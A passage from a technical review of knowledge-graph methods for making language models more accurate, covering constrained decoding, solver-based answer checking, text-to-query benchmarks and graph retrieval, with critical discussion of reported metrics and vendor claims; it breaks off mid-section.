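Luo and colleagues tested the system on two sets of questions about Freebase, a large general-purpose knowledge graph. They report the hit rate, the share of questions for which at least one correct answer appears in the output. The system reached 92.6 percent on WebQSP and 75.8 percent on the harder Complex WebQuestions. The best earlier methods in their comparison reached 90.7 and 69.5 percent, and ChatGPT without the graph reached 59.3 and 34.7 percent. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison between methods is now more informative than the scores.

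Most of the gain depended on training. With the constraint in place and ChatGPT writing the final answers, Luo and colleagues got a hit rate of only 28 percent from a small model they had not trained for the task. After training, the same small model brought the hit rate to almost 93 percent. The tree restricts the model to paths that exist in the graph, but most of those paths have nothing to do with the question. On Complex WebQuestions, removing the constraint from the trained system left the hit rate almost unchanged, but only 48.1 percent of the correct answers then came with a path that exists in the graph. In one example, the system without the constraint correctly answered that the football player JaMarcus Russell is from Mobile, after writing a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa.

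With the constraint, 100 percent of the correct answers had a real path, which Luo and colleagues call "faithful reasoning" with no hallucination. The method guarantees this figure because the small model cannot write any other kind of path. But the larger model can write the final answer without using the paths, so they may not be what produced it. A real path also may not entail the answer at its end. In the example Luo and colleagues use to introduce paths, they infer from "Alice is married to Bob" and "Bob is the father of Charlie" that Alice is Charlie's mother, but she could be his stepmother.

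The gains were smaller in medicine. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a graph built from UMLS raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 64 to 66 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 75 to 79 percent. Luo and colleagues suggest that medical graphs are harder for the method because reasoning over them takes specialized knowledge, whereas language models already have much of the common sense needed for everyday graphs.

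### How masking distorts the odds

Blocking tokens one at a time has a less obvious cost. Suppose a developer allows only two answers to Ana's question: "You can take them together" and "Do not take them together". Left alone, the model would usually write something else, such as "You should ask your doctor first". Its probabilities are:

| Opening | Probability of the opening | Probability of the allowed ending | Probability of the whole answer |
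|---|---|---|---|
| A: "You" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B: "Do" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The model gives the warning ten times the probability of the dangerous answer. But masking checks only whether an opening can still lead to an allowed answer. Both openings can, so their probabilities don't change, and the model still starts with "You" nine times in ten. After that, the only permitted ending is "can take them together". With the constraint, the model usually calls the combination safe, which it would almost never do otherwise.

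*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. If *y* is the text so far and *v* a possible next token, the right probability for *v* is

$$p(v\mid y,\ \text{valid finish})=p(v\mid y)\cdot\frac{h(yv)}{h(y)}$$

where *h* is the probability that the model, continuing freely, would end up with an allowed answer. At the start of Ana's answer, *h* is 0.009 + 0.09 = 0.099. Opening A therefore gets 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099, or about 9 percent, and opening B gets about 91 percent. Masking in effect sets *h* to 1 for every token that has any valid ending at all, however improbable.

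Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, observed the effect in Mixtral. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90 percent of the time. Then they added a constraint that allowed any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. Under masking, the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30 percent, because whenever the model started with 0, it had to write 00000.

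Graph-constrained reasoning is less prone to this problem. Its published formula multiplies the model's probabilities by 1 or 0 without rescaling them, and it keeps ten candidates instead of one. If it kept both of Ana's openings to the end, it would rank the warning first, at 0.09 against 0.009. It can still go wrong if it drops a candidate before reaching the likely part of it.

The simplest remedy is to let the model write freely and discard every answer that isn't allowed. This gives exactly the right odds, and takes about ten tries on average in Ana's case. For a long answer under strict rules, it could take impractically long. Computing *h* is just as hard, because it sums over every possible continuation.

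Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates *h* from its earlier samples. It starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability each blocked token had. Suppose its first answer to Ana is "You can take them together". The recorded probabilities show that 99 percent of the probability after "You" leads to forbidden text, so ASAp cuts the weight of that opening from 0.9 to 0.009. "Do" keeps its full weight of 0.1, so the next attempt has about a 92 percent chance of starting with "Do". Park and colleagues proved that the method converges to the right odds, but on some programming problems it had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

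Correcting the probabilities also did not reliably produce more correct programs. On one problem, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another, masking produced 363 correct samples and ASAp produced 69. A perfect correction restores the model's relative probabilities among the allowed answers, which helps only if those probabilities favor good answers. If the model gave "You can take them together" a higher probability than the other allowed answers, it would still do so after the correction.

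Newer methods mainly reduce computing time. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 of the model's unrestricted outputs to train a small program to predict *h*. On a set of programming grammars, its output probabilities were four to five times closer to the correct ones than masking's, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions, and it took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. For one full database grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single sample, while the new method took three to four seconds. However, Özgü and colleagues tried only four database queries, and plain masking was still best on one. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model itself under the constraint, rewarding whole outputs.

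### A solver as checker

A developer can also let the model write freely and then test the output with a program. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this as Automated Reasoning checks, mainly for companies that answer questions about written policies. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) first described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. An, Bayless and colleagues later published a fuller version under the same title. CAV's *Accepted Papers* lists that version among the conference's industrial experience reports and case studies.

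A language model first translates the policy document into logical rules *M*, which experts can then review. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises *P* and a conclusion *C*. By default, all three translations must agree. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, then compares *P* and *C* with *M*.

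To find out whether *C* follows, the solver tries to make *M*, *P* and the opposite of *C* true together. If that is impossible, the answer is valid. If *M*, *P* and *C* cannot all be true, it is invalid. If both combinations are possible, the answer is undetermined, and the system labels it "satisfiable". With the four statements about Ana, "You need a bleeding warning" would be valid, "You need no warning" invalid, and "You will bleed" undetermined. A separate verdict, which takes priority over the others, covers premises that contradict the rules. It would apply to the gel user, whose two conflicting rules would otherwise let the solver prove any answer.

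An and colleagues illustrate the method with a park that charges $50, reduced by a quarter in the low season. A senior who has $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot says no. This is correct if the senior pays without credit, because the ticket costs $35.75 after the usual senior discount of 40 percent, a $10 processing fee and 10 percent tax. But the park also sells credit at 60 cents on the dollar. Although using it reduces the senior discount to 25 percent, a senior who buys $15 of credit for $9 pays $35.34 in total, so $35.40 is enough. The solver found both cases and returned "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's answer when asked to judge it.

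### What the 99 percent means

An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4 percent. They borrow the word from logic but define it as a rate:

$$\text{soundness}=1-\frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}=1-\frac{10}{1689}\approx 99.4\%$$

The 1,689 decisions come from running 563 test cases three times each. By this definition, a checker that never approved anything would score 100 percent. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining, and also report others. The system approved 179 answers, of which 169 were correct, so about one in 18 was wrong. It failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 correct answers in the tests, or 85 percent. Its overall accuracy was 42.4 percent.

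| Checker | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Share of approvals that were right | Share of correct answers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations must agree | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Solver, one translation | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three language models as judges, all must agree | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |

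An and colleagues defend their definition by pointing out that companies running chatbots want to know how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval. That is reasonable for an operator, but a customer who has just received an approved answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be right, which is 94.4 percent. On this measure, the solver leads a single language model by less than two percentage points, a gap that could easily be chance with only 179 approvals. The solver makes fewer wrong approvals largely because it makes fewer approvals overall. Unlike a language model's verdict, each of its proofs comes with a list of the rules used, which an expert can check.

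AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" in a June 2026 product notice, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*, but doesn't define the figure there. In the research paper, the figure near 99 percent is soundness, while the share of correct responses detected is 14.9 percent.

All but one of the paper's authors are affiliated with AWS. AWS charges for every validation request, whatever the result, according to its *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, yet the paper declares no competing interests. The test set expands a public one, but AWS has not released the expansion, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly. An and colleagues made the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or reversing a claim, and they caution that real models may make other kinds of errors.

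Low confirmation rates matter less if a chatbot can revise its answer. Using policies from six businesses, An and colleagues sent the solver's feedback to a language model, and the share of valid answers rose from 9 to 46 percent after three rounds. The same checker decided which answers were valid, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what the checker accepts. A separate test gives some reassurance, because the checker ended up approving a revised answer to only one of 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the document, while three language models acting as judges approved nine.

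Even a correct "valid" result covers only what the rules have variables for. AWS gives the example of a student who says "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is real, the system may approve the claim. A drug policy with no variable for how a patient takes diclofenac would not distinguish a gel from a tablet. The product returns a finding but never blocks an answer, so any response to the finding has to come from the developer's own software.

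### Checking the translation

Using three translations of each answer instead of one cut the wrong approvals from 27 to 10, with the same solver and rules. So at least some of the errors came from translating the answers. Others may have come from the rules, which a language model had also translated and nobody had reviewed for this test.

A developer could skip the translation and have another language model judge the answer directly. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for symbolic checks, objects that soundness then becomes a matter of probability. The objection is correct, but a solver has a similar problem when its input comes from a language model. Its proof is certain, but the formulas it was given may not mean the same as the original text, and no solver can check this because it processes only formulas.

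Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) translates a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, then uses a program to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. The paper tries this on Texas's transportation code and its parks and wildlife code. Disagreement shows that something went wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence, because "blood thinner" could become "anticoagulant" on the first pass and stay that way on every later one. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) instead tests a translation on concrete cases, and reports near-perfect precision on the part of its benchmarks where the method reaches a verdict. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026)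 translates each step of a model's written reasoning as well as its answer, which can reveal a faulty argument behind a correct answer but requires many more translations.

Experts can catch errors that these methods miss, because they know what the text was supposed to mean. An and colleagues had people review the rules their system extracted from the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The policy begins with the rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund, and lists exceptions much later. The language model turned the opening into a rule without exceptions, so the system treated it as impossible for a passenger to have been denied boarding on a flight that operated. Another passage offers a possible refund for a five-hour delay, but the wording alone doesn't settle whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it.

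The review took several hours of work. Before it, the system wrongly approved 2 of the 62 test answers, and afterward it wrongly approved none. That is encouraging, but the result rests on only 20 approvals, and the reviewers had access to about two thirds of the tests while they worked. The system confirmed 45.5 percent of the correct answers after the review, up from 25 percent, so even with expert-reviewed rules it failed to confirm 24 of the 44.

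## Experiments in which the model writes a query and the graph answers

A solver needs a translation of the model's answer into logic. A developer can instead have the model translate only the question, into a formal query, and let a database find the answer. This usually takes four steps:

1. A program gives the model the user's question and the graph's ontology.
2. The model writes a query in a database language. SPARQL and Cypher are common ones for graphs.
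3. The database runs the query and returns the matching values.
4. The model words those values as an answer.

Anyone who can read the query can see how the database found the values. But as with a solver's proof, the result depends on how well the model translated the question. The database receives only the query, so it can't detect when the query answers a different question.

Chen, Ozsoy and colleagues (2026), in *CypherGuard*, give the example "How many countries does Germany maintain diplomatic relations with?" A model might turn this into the following Cypher query:

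```
MATCH (:Country {name:'Germany'})-[:hasDiplomaticRelationWith]-(c:Country)
RETURN count(c)
```

The first line describes a pattern in which a diplomatic relation links Germany to some country *c*, and the second counts the matches. The syntax is correct, every name appears in the ontology, and the database returns a number. But the number is too high, because the graph stores most diplomatic relations twice, once in each direction, and a link without an arrow matches both copies. If Germany had relations with only France, Japan and Brazil, the query would return 6, and the model would report six countries. With an arrow pointing from Germany to *c*, the query would return 3.

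Even with the arrow, the query counts correctly only if the graph stores every link in that direction. Chen and colleagues found a matching reverse link for 95.2 percent of the diplomatic links in their graph. If the link with Brazil ran only from Brazil to Germany, the query with the arrow would return 2. Leaving out the arrow and counting each country once, with `count(DISTINCT c)`, would return 3 either way. The ontology doesn't show how often the graph stores a relation in both directions, so a model given only the ontology must write the query without that information.

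Researchers measure separately whether a query runs and whether it returns the right result. To check the result, they usually run an expert's reference query on the same data and compare the two outputs.

### The insurance benchmark

Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, tested whether GPT-4 answered business questions better through a graph than through ordinary database tables. They took 13 tables from a standard data model for insurers, put a couple of rows in each, and wrote 43 questions about claims, policies and losses. In one version, the prompt contained the table definitions, and GPT-4 wrote a query in SQL, the usual language for such databases. In the other, the prompt contained an ontology of the insurance business, and GPT-4 wrote a query in SPARQL. Software then converted each SPARQL query into SQL using a mapping between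 the ontology and the tables, so both versions drew on the same data.

Over several weeks of repeated runs, GPT-4 averaged 16.7 percent accuracy with SQL and 54.2 percent with the graph. It got 27 of the 43 questions wrong in every run with SQL, compared with 5 with the graph. In SQL, it invented column names, filter values and joins, while in SPARQL it used real relations but followed them in the wrong direction or skipped a step between two entities.

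The scoring counted a query as wrong if it returned the database's internal identifier for a claim instead of the claim number, which was strict because a user could easily have asked for the missing column. The scoring was also lenient, because the tables had so few rows that a wrong query could return the right result by luck.

More seriously, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a graph. The ontology and the mapping contained knowledge about the business and how the tables fit together that the SQL prompt lacked. Sequeda and colleagues acknowledge that one could call the result predictable for this reason. They didn't test GPT-4 on SQL with the same knowledge written out in plain English. All three worked for data.world, a company that sells software for querying data through knowledge graphs, and they ran the experiment on its platform.

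In *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, Allemang and Sequeda (2024) tried to catch missing steps and relations written in the wrong direction automatically. They added a program that compares each query with the ontology before the database runs it. Suppose a user asks for all the policies that an agent sold, and GPT-4 writes the pattern "agent, sold by agent, policy". The ontology requires the subject of "sold by agent" to be a policy, so the program describes the mismatch in an English sentence and GPT-4 rewrites the query. If the query still fails after three repairs, the system answers that it doesn't know.

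Some errors came from GPT-4's general knowledge of insurance. It tended to link a claim directly to a policy, as most people would, but in this ontology a claim is against a "policy coverage detail", which has a policy.

The results by type of question, with the unmodified 2023 versions for comparison, were:

| Type of question | SQL, 2023 | Graph, 2023 | Graph with repairs, 2024 | "Don't know", 2024 |
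|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 43 questions | 16.7% | 54.2% | 72.6% | 8.0% |
| Simple report, up to four tables | 25.5% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 12.9% |
| Calculation, up to four tables | 37.4% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 6.0% |
| Simple report, more than four tables | 0% | 35.7% | 76.3% | 3.5% |
| Calculation, more than four tables | 0% | 38.5% | 60.6% | 8.4% |

The repaired system gave a wrong answer 19.4 percent of the time. Excluding the cases where it reported that it could not answer, about one in five of its answers was wrong.

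Allemang and Sequeda describe a gain of almost 30 points, from 42.9 to 72.6 percent. But the lower figure leaves out correct queries that the check rejected at the first attempt. The same kind of prompt with no check scored 54.2 percent in 2023, which suggests a gain closer to 18 points.

The check also ignores filters. If a user asked for the policies an agent sold last year, a query for all the agent's policies would pass. In the repair step, GPT-4 receives the faulty query and the list of problems but not the original question, so it can make the query fit the ontology while moving it further from what the user wanted.

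### Newer models

GPT-4's scores are now largely out of date. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, reran 11 of the insurance questions, 20 times each. Given only the table definitions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both scored 64.5 percent, compared with 32.7 percent for GPT-4 on the same questions in 2023. Ganz and Perigaud then had a language model design three extra tables that combined some of the original ones. SQL accuracy rose to 90.0 percent for Sonnet and 84.1 percent for Codex, without any graph. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from a weaker model and an awkward set of tables.

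Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells an alternative called a semantic layer. People define measures, such as total loss, and the ways a user may break them down, such as by policy. The model only chooses among these definitions, and ordinary software writes the SQL. With the extra tables, this approach scored 98.2 percent with Sonnet and 100 percent with Codex. Without them, it scored 72.7 percent because it couldn't handle 3 of the 11 questions. For those, it returned an error message, which is safer than a plausible wrong number. Ganz and Perigaud write that the semantic layer never silently returns wrong data, but this holds only if the model picks the right measure. If it chose loss payments when the user wanted total losses, the figure would be accurate but wouldn't answer the user's question.

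These 11 questions have become too easy to distinguish between good systems. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports that a competing vendor's software, which doesn't need handwritten definitions, answered correctly in all 220 runs.

Another vendor study comes closer to the comparison missing from the insurance benchmark. Rumiantsau and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, compared SQL written from the table definitions alone with SQL written from the same definitions plus a document explaining the business terms. Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* describes the test, in which Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100 questions about a retailer. The document accounted for nearly all the significant variation in accuracy, and the choice among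 these models for almost none. If that is right, the benefit comes from the written knowledge, which doesn't have to take the form of a graph.

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, tested how much an ontology still helps when the data is already in a graph. They gave seven models 210 questions about UniProt, a large public database of proteins, and let them send trial queries to the database before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 95.6 percent right without an ontology and 95.2 percent with UniProt's own ontology. Gemma-4-31B rose from 15.7 percent without the ontology to 44.4 percent with it, and got 52.7 percent with a summary that a program had compiled from the data.

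A strong model may do without the ontology because it can explore the database, or because it memorized UniProt during training. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) found clear signs of such memorization in older models. When the researchers asked for a query on an imaginary graph, one model gave the correct Wikidata identifier instead. High scores on public graphs may therefore not carry over to a hospital's or company's private graph. Scores also depend on the type of question. Orzechowski and colleagues generated their questions from templates, and Sonnet 5.5 was far less accurate on UniProt questions that people had written.

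The 2026 TEXT2SPARQL challenge included a company graph with no documentation. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which used GPT-5.2 and beat seven others. On English questions, its F1 score was 0.85 on the company graph and 0.72 on DBpedia, a public graph drawn from Wikipedia. (F1 is 1 when a system returns all the right values and no wrong ones.) So a model can do well on a graph it hasn't memorized. However, the company graph had only 13 classes and 30 properties, the winners gave their system the previous year's questions as examples, and each graph had only 50 questions.

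### Five biomedical graphs

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (November 2026) gave five models 150 questions about drugs, the brain and mental processes. Each model answered once from its parametric knowledge, with no database, and once by writing queries for five graphs. Fifty questions needed a single fact, 70 were multi-hop, and 30 required what the researchers call high-level reasoning across parts of the graphs.

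The table gives the share of exactly correct answers without the graphs, followed by the share with them:

| Model | Parseable queries | Queries with the right result | Single fact | Multi-hop | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 91% | 92 → 95% | 80 → 88% | 78 → 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 92% | 86% | 88 → 90% | 68 → 72% | 65 → 70% |
| Llama 3 | 87% | 72% | 85 → 88% | 55 → 55% | 52 → 50% |
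| Qwen | 85% | 70% | 83 → 86% | 54 → 54% | 50 → 48% |
| BioGPT | 89% | 63% | 78 → 80% | 40 → 45% | 38 → 42% |

GPT-5.1 gained 8 points on multi-hop questions. Llama 3 and Qwen gained nothing on those and lost 2 points on reasoning, although these are the questions that a store of linked facts should help with most. This may be because the program recorded an empty answer whenever a model wrote an invalid query, even if the model could have answered correctly from memory. A model that writes poor queries can therefore lose about as many answers as it gains. BioGPT wrote the worst queries but still gained, perhaps because it could answer the fewest questions correctly from memory.

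Errors may also arise when the result is put into words. Gemini's queries returned the right result 86 percent of the time, but only about 78 percent of its answers were exactly correct, averaged over all 150 questions.

The smaller differences mean little. With 30 reasoning questions, 2 points is less than one question, and GPT-5.1's gain of 8 points on 70 questions is between five and six questions. Some of the scores are also puzzling, because a single run on 30 questions can give 83 or 87 percent but not 85. The figures may be averages over several runs, but Sarabadani and colleagues don't say how many runs they did. They describe a method for computing confidence intervals but don't report any.

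The benchmark also favors the graphs, because the researchers took the right answer to each question from a reference query they ran on the graphs. A model answering from memory could name a real effect of a drug and be marked wrong because the graph didn't list it. A language model produced one of the five graphs, GDPKG-LLM, and two of the three researchers had helped to create that graph. The gains therefore show better agreement with these graphs, which is useful only if the graphs are correct and reasonably complete.

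Sarabadani and colleagues also conclude that using the graphs reduced hallucinations in every model. They tabulate hallucination rates only without the graphs, from 7 percent for GPT-5.1 to 30 percent for BioGPT, so readers can't tell how large the reduction was. Some reduction was almost inevitable, because they count an answer as a hallucination if it contains a claim that isn't in the graph, and facts retrieved from the graph are always in it. If a model queried the graph for the wrong drug's side effects, the reply could harm the patient without counting as a hallucination.

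### Valid queries with wrong answers

GPT-5.1's 5-point gap between parseable and correct queries is small compared with the gaps in other tests. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini 2,348 questions about seven graphs. Its queries ran 93.5 percent of the time but gave the right result only 63.4 percent of the time. *Agentic SPARQL* (Dobriy, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by splitting each of 19 datasets across several servers, so GPT-5.2 had to work out where to look. Between 97 and 98 percent of its queries ran, but only 42 to 45 percent of its final answers were right. GPT-5.2 was running at minimum reasoning effort, so it could probably have done better.

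When a query fails to run, the database reports an error and the model can try again. A query that runs but returns nothing may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues' system uses both signals, along with examples of good queries and a list of rules that a language model drew up from past mistakes. It corrects relation names and arrows that conflict with the ontology, and it measures how often the graph stores a relation in both directions, which fixes the query about Germany. With these additions, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose to 88.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 71.8 to 94.7 percent. Repairing and rerunning queries that failed or returned nothing helped most, and without that step GPT-5.4 mini's score fell by 10.8 points.

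On a second set of questions, the system raised Sonnet's score only from 56.6 to 62.5 percent. Ozsoy works for Neo4j, the company behind the database, but the paper openly reports the system's remaining errors. On the first set, most of them came from queries that ran and returned plausible but wrong rows, which trigger none of the system's repairs.

Orzechowski and colleagues tested whether an ontology can catch such errors. A check against UniProt's published ontology flagged 18.9 percent of the models' wrong answers, but also 16.8 percent of their right ones, so it did little better than flagging answers at random. Many of the false alarms occurred because the ontology left out terms that the data uses. It also contradicted the data in places, for example by requiring decimal numbers for a property whose 139 values are all whole numbers. The rules that Allemang and Sequeda published in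 2024 flagged most answers, both right and wrong. One likely reason is that two of those rules reject queries that return identifiers, which a business user may not understand but a biologist may have asked for.

Most of the errors that the checks missed were ones that can't be detected with an ontology. Orzechowski and colleagues give the example of a query that answers "Who founded Dublin?" with everyone born in Dublin. A birthplace can be a city and the people born there are people, so the query fits the ontology. Two annotators examined a sample of the wrong answers that no check had flagged. They agreed on the cause of 41, and in 34 of these the query had followed the wrong path through the graph or used the wrong filter or scope.

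In this test, the models corrected 28.3 percent of the wrong answers that the published ontology flagged and made only 1 percent of the flagged right answers wrong, so false alarms did little damage. But no model's overall accuracy rose by more than about one percentage point, because there were few wrong answers to fix and the check missed many of them.

A language model can do better at spotting these errors because it can compare the query with the question. Orzechowski and colleagues changed the meaning of some correct queries, for instance by replacing a minimum with a maximum. Checks based on UniProt's ontology caught none of these changes, while a language model acting as judge caught every one it was shown. On real answers, the judge also caught more errors than the published ontology did, with a similar rate of false alarms. But its objections were harder for the models to ignore,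 and when they revised their answers in response, they spoiled more correct answers than they fixed.

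## Experiments in which retrieved graph facts are added to the prompt

A formal query returns the right answer only if the model writes exactly the right query. Retrieval-augmented generation is less strict, because a program just adds relevant-looking facts to the prompt, and the model can fill gaps in the graph from its parametric knowledge.

Researchers usually compare adding graph facts to the prompt with plain text retrieval. A program cuts documents into passages, computes an embedding for each, and adds to the prompt the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This works well when one passage contains the answer, but less well for multi-hop questions. If a user asks which enzyme the active ingredient in Advil inhibits, the passage about ibuprofen and cyclooxygenase may not mention Advil, but a graph can link Advil to ibuprofen and ibuprofen to cyclooxygenase.

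### Following paths from the question

Think-on-Graph, a method from 2024, searches an existing graph step by step:

1. A program finds the question's entities in the graph, here "Advil".
2. It lists the relations that lead away from them, and the model picks the most promising, such as "has active ingredient".
3. The program follows those relations to new entities, and the model chooses which to keep, here "ibuprofen".
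4. The model judges whether the paths so far are enough to answer the question. If not, the search continues from the new entities.
5. The model answers from the paths it has collected.

In Reasoning on Graphs, an earlier method from some of the researchers behind graph-constrained reasoning, the model first writes a plan, which is a chain of relations such as "has active ingredient, has disposition". A program then fetches the paths in the graph that match the plan, and the model answers from those paths. A plan fails if it uses a relation name that isn't in the graph. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, Readi, in which the model edits its plan when this happens.

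These methods cost nothing to build if a suitable graph already exists, but they take several calls to the model per question. Running Qwen3-235B on their questions from WebQSP, the Freebase question set, cost Zhu and colleagues about $64 with Think-on-Graph and $58 with Readi.

### Summarizing clusters of an extracted graph

Most organizations have documents but no graph. Microsoft's GraphRAG builds a graph from the documents. A language model extracts entities and relations from each passage, and a clustering algorithm groups closely linked entities into "communities", with small communities nested inside larger ones. The language model then summarizes each community.

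The system has two ways of answering, which Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, tested separately. Local search finds the entities that match the question and retrieves their neighbors and the summaries of small communities. Global search uses only the summaries of large communities. *TRIAGE* (2026) writes the selection of summaries as

$$R(q)=\{\,s(C_i) : C_i\in \text{top-}K\ \text{by}\ \mathrm{rel}(q,s(C_i))\,\}$$

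where *q* is the question, *s(Cᵢ)* is the summary of community *i*, and rel measures how relevant that summary is to the question. The model drafts partial answers from the chosen summaries, and the system drops the unhelpful ones and combines the rest.

Global search suits broad questions, such as what a hospital's guidelines have in common, but a summary can lose details. For example, a summary of a community about blood-thinning drugs might warn against combining them with anti-inflammatory drugs but omit the exception for diclofenac gel.

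GraphRAG is expensive to build because a model has to read all the text and write summaries. In *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) spent $13.19 and 1.72 hours per million tokens of text to build it with GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model. HippoRAG2, which also extracts a graph but uses it only to find passages of the original text, cost $2.85 per million tokens.

Running costs differ even more. On medical text, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, measured an average of 954 tokens per question for plain text retrieval, 1,020 for HippoRAG2, 39,821 for GraphRAG's local search and 332,881 for its global search. (Elsewhere they put the global prompt at no more than 40,000 tokens, so the largest figure may count every call to the model.)

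### Giving an agent graph tools

In a third design, the model works as an agent that decides what to look up, choosing at each step among tools such as a text search or a prepared graph query. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Wedge, Stutter and colleagues tested this design at the National Innovation Centre for Data in Newcastle.

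Their graph records which sections each Wikipedia article has, which paragraphs each section has, and which other articles they link to. It contains no expert-checked facts. It can record that the article on ibuprofen has a section called "Interactions", but not that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin. A program read this structure from Wikipedia's markup, so the researchers needed no language model to extract it. The graph has about 5.8 million nodes and 22 million links. The passages also needed embeddings, as they do in plain text retrieval.

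Wedge and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 510 questions from MoNaCo, a set of complex questions that people wrote about Wikipedia. One question asks for every battle between the Dutch and the English in three wars, with the victor of each. In one version, the model had no retrieval. In another, it could search the text and use a calculator. In the third, it also had nine other tools, for example to search article titles, list an article's sections, read chosen sections or find a path of links between two articles. The agents had instructions to answer "unknown" if they couldn't find the information they needed. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, graded the answers.

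The table gives the median of three runs, except for the share of answers fully correct, which follows from the counts above it:

| | No retrieval | Text search | Text search and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 174 | 58 | 142 |
| Answered with an error or omission | 301 | 84 | 191 |
| Not answered | 35 | 363 | 177 |
| Share of answers fully correct | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| Strict score | −127 | −31 | −49 |
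| Score with partial credit | 40.5 | 35 | 63 |
| Tokens per question | 1,108 | 41,694 | 45,695 |

The National Innovation Centre for Data's *Graph-Powered AI Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Answer Accuracy* reports that the share of questions answered, rightly or wrongly, rose "from 29% to nearly 66%". The share answered fully correctly rose from about 11% to 28%.

The graph tools mainly made the agent answer more often. The share of its answers that were fully correct was about the same as with text search alone, and the number of flawed answers more than doubled. The paper's title is accurate only in comparison with the model that had no retrieval. Even in that comparison, flawed answers fell by 37 percent, less than the halving mentioned in the abstract.

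Which system is best depends on how much harm a mistake does. The strict score adds a point for a fully correct answer and subtracts one for any other answer, and text search alone scores higher on it than the version with the graph. The lenient score gives half a point for an incomplete answer with no false claims and subtracts only half a point for an answer that mixes true and false claims. The institute's "80% improvement in truthfulness" is the rise from 35 to 63 on the lenient score. By the strict counts, adding the graph helps overall only if a flawed answer does less than about 79 percent as much harm as a correct one does good. That could be true for a trivia site but probably not for a hospital.

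It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the graph. The agent regularly searched titles, listed sections and read selected ones. It hardly ever used the links between articles and never used the tool for finding paths. Wedge and colleagues had also added an example to the prompt that suggested going from titles to sections. Text search with a table of contents might have worked as well.

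Neo4j funded the study, which used its database. Its chief scientist calls the system "both better and cheaper" in the institute's announcement. The graph version used about 10 percent more tokens per question than text search, but less than half as many per fully correct answer.

GPT-5.4 gave the most fully correct answers when it used no retrieval. Wedge and colleagues point out that models are trained on Wikipedia. They expect retrieval to do relatively better on private documents, but their study did not test this.

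### Facts the model already knows

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested four models, from the small GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5.2, separately on known and unknown facts. When the graph was used, an agent found the question's entities, wrote a Cypher query and added the resulting rows to the prompt. The same agent wrote the queries for all four models, so differences in their query-writing skill could not affect the comparison.

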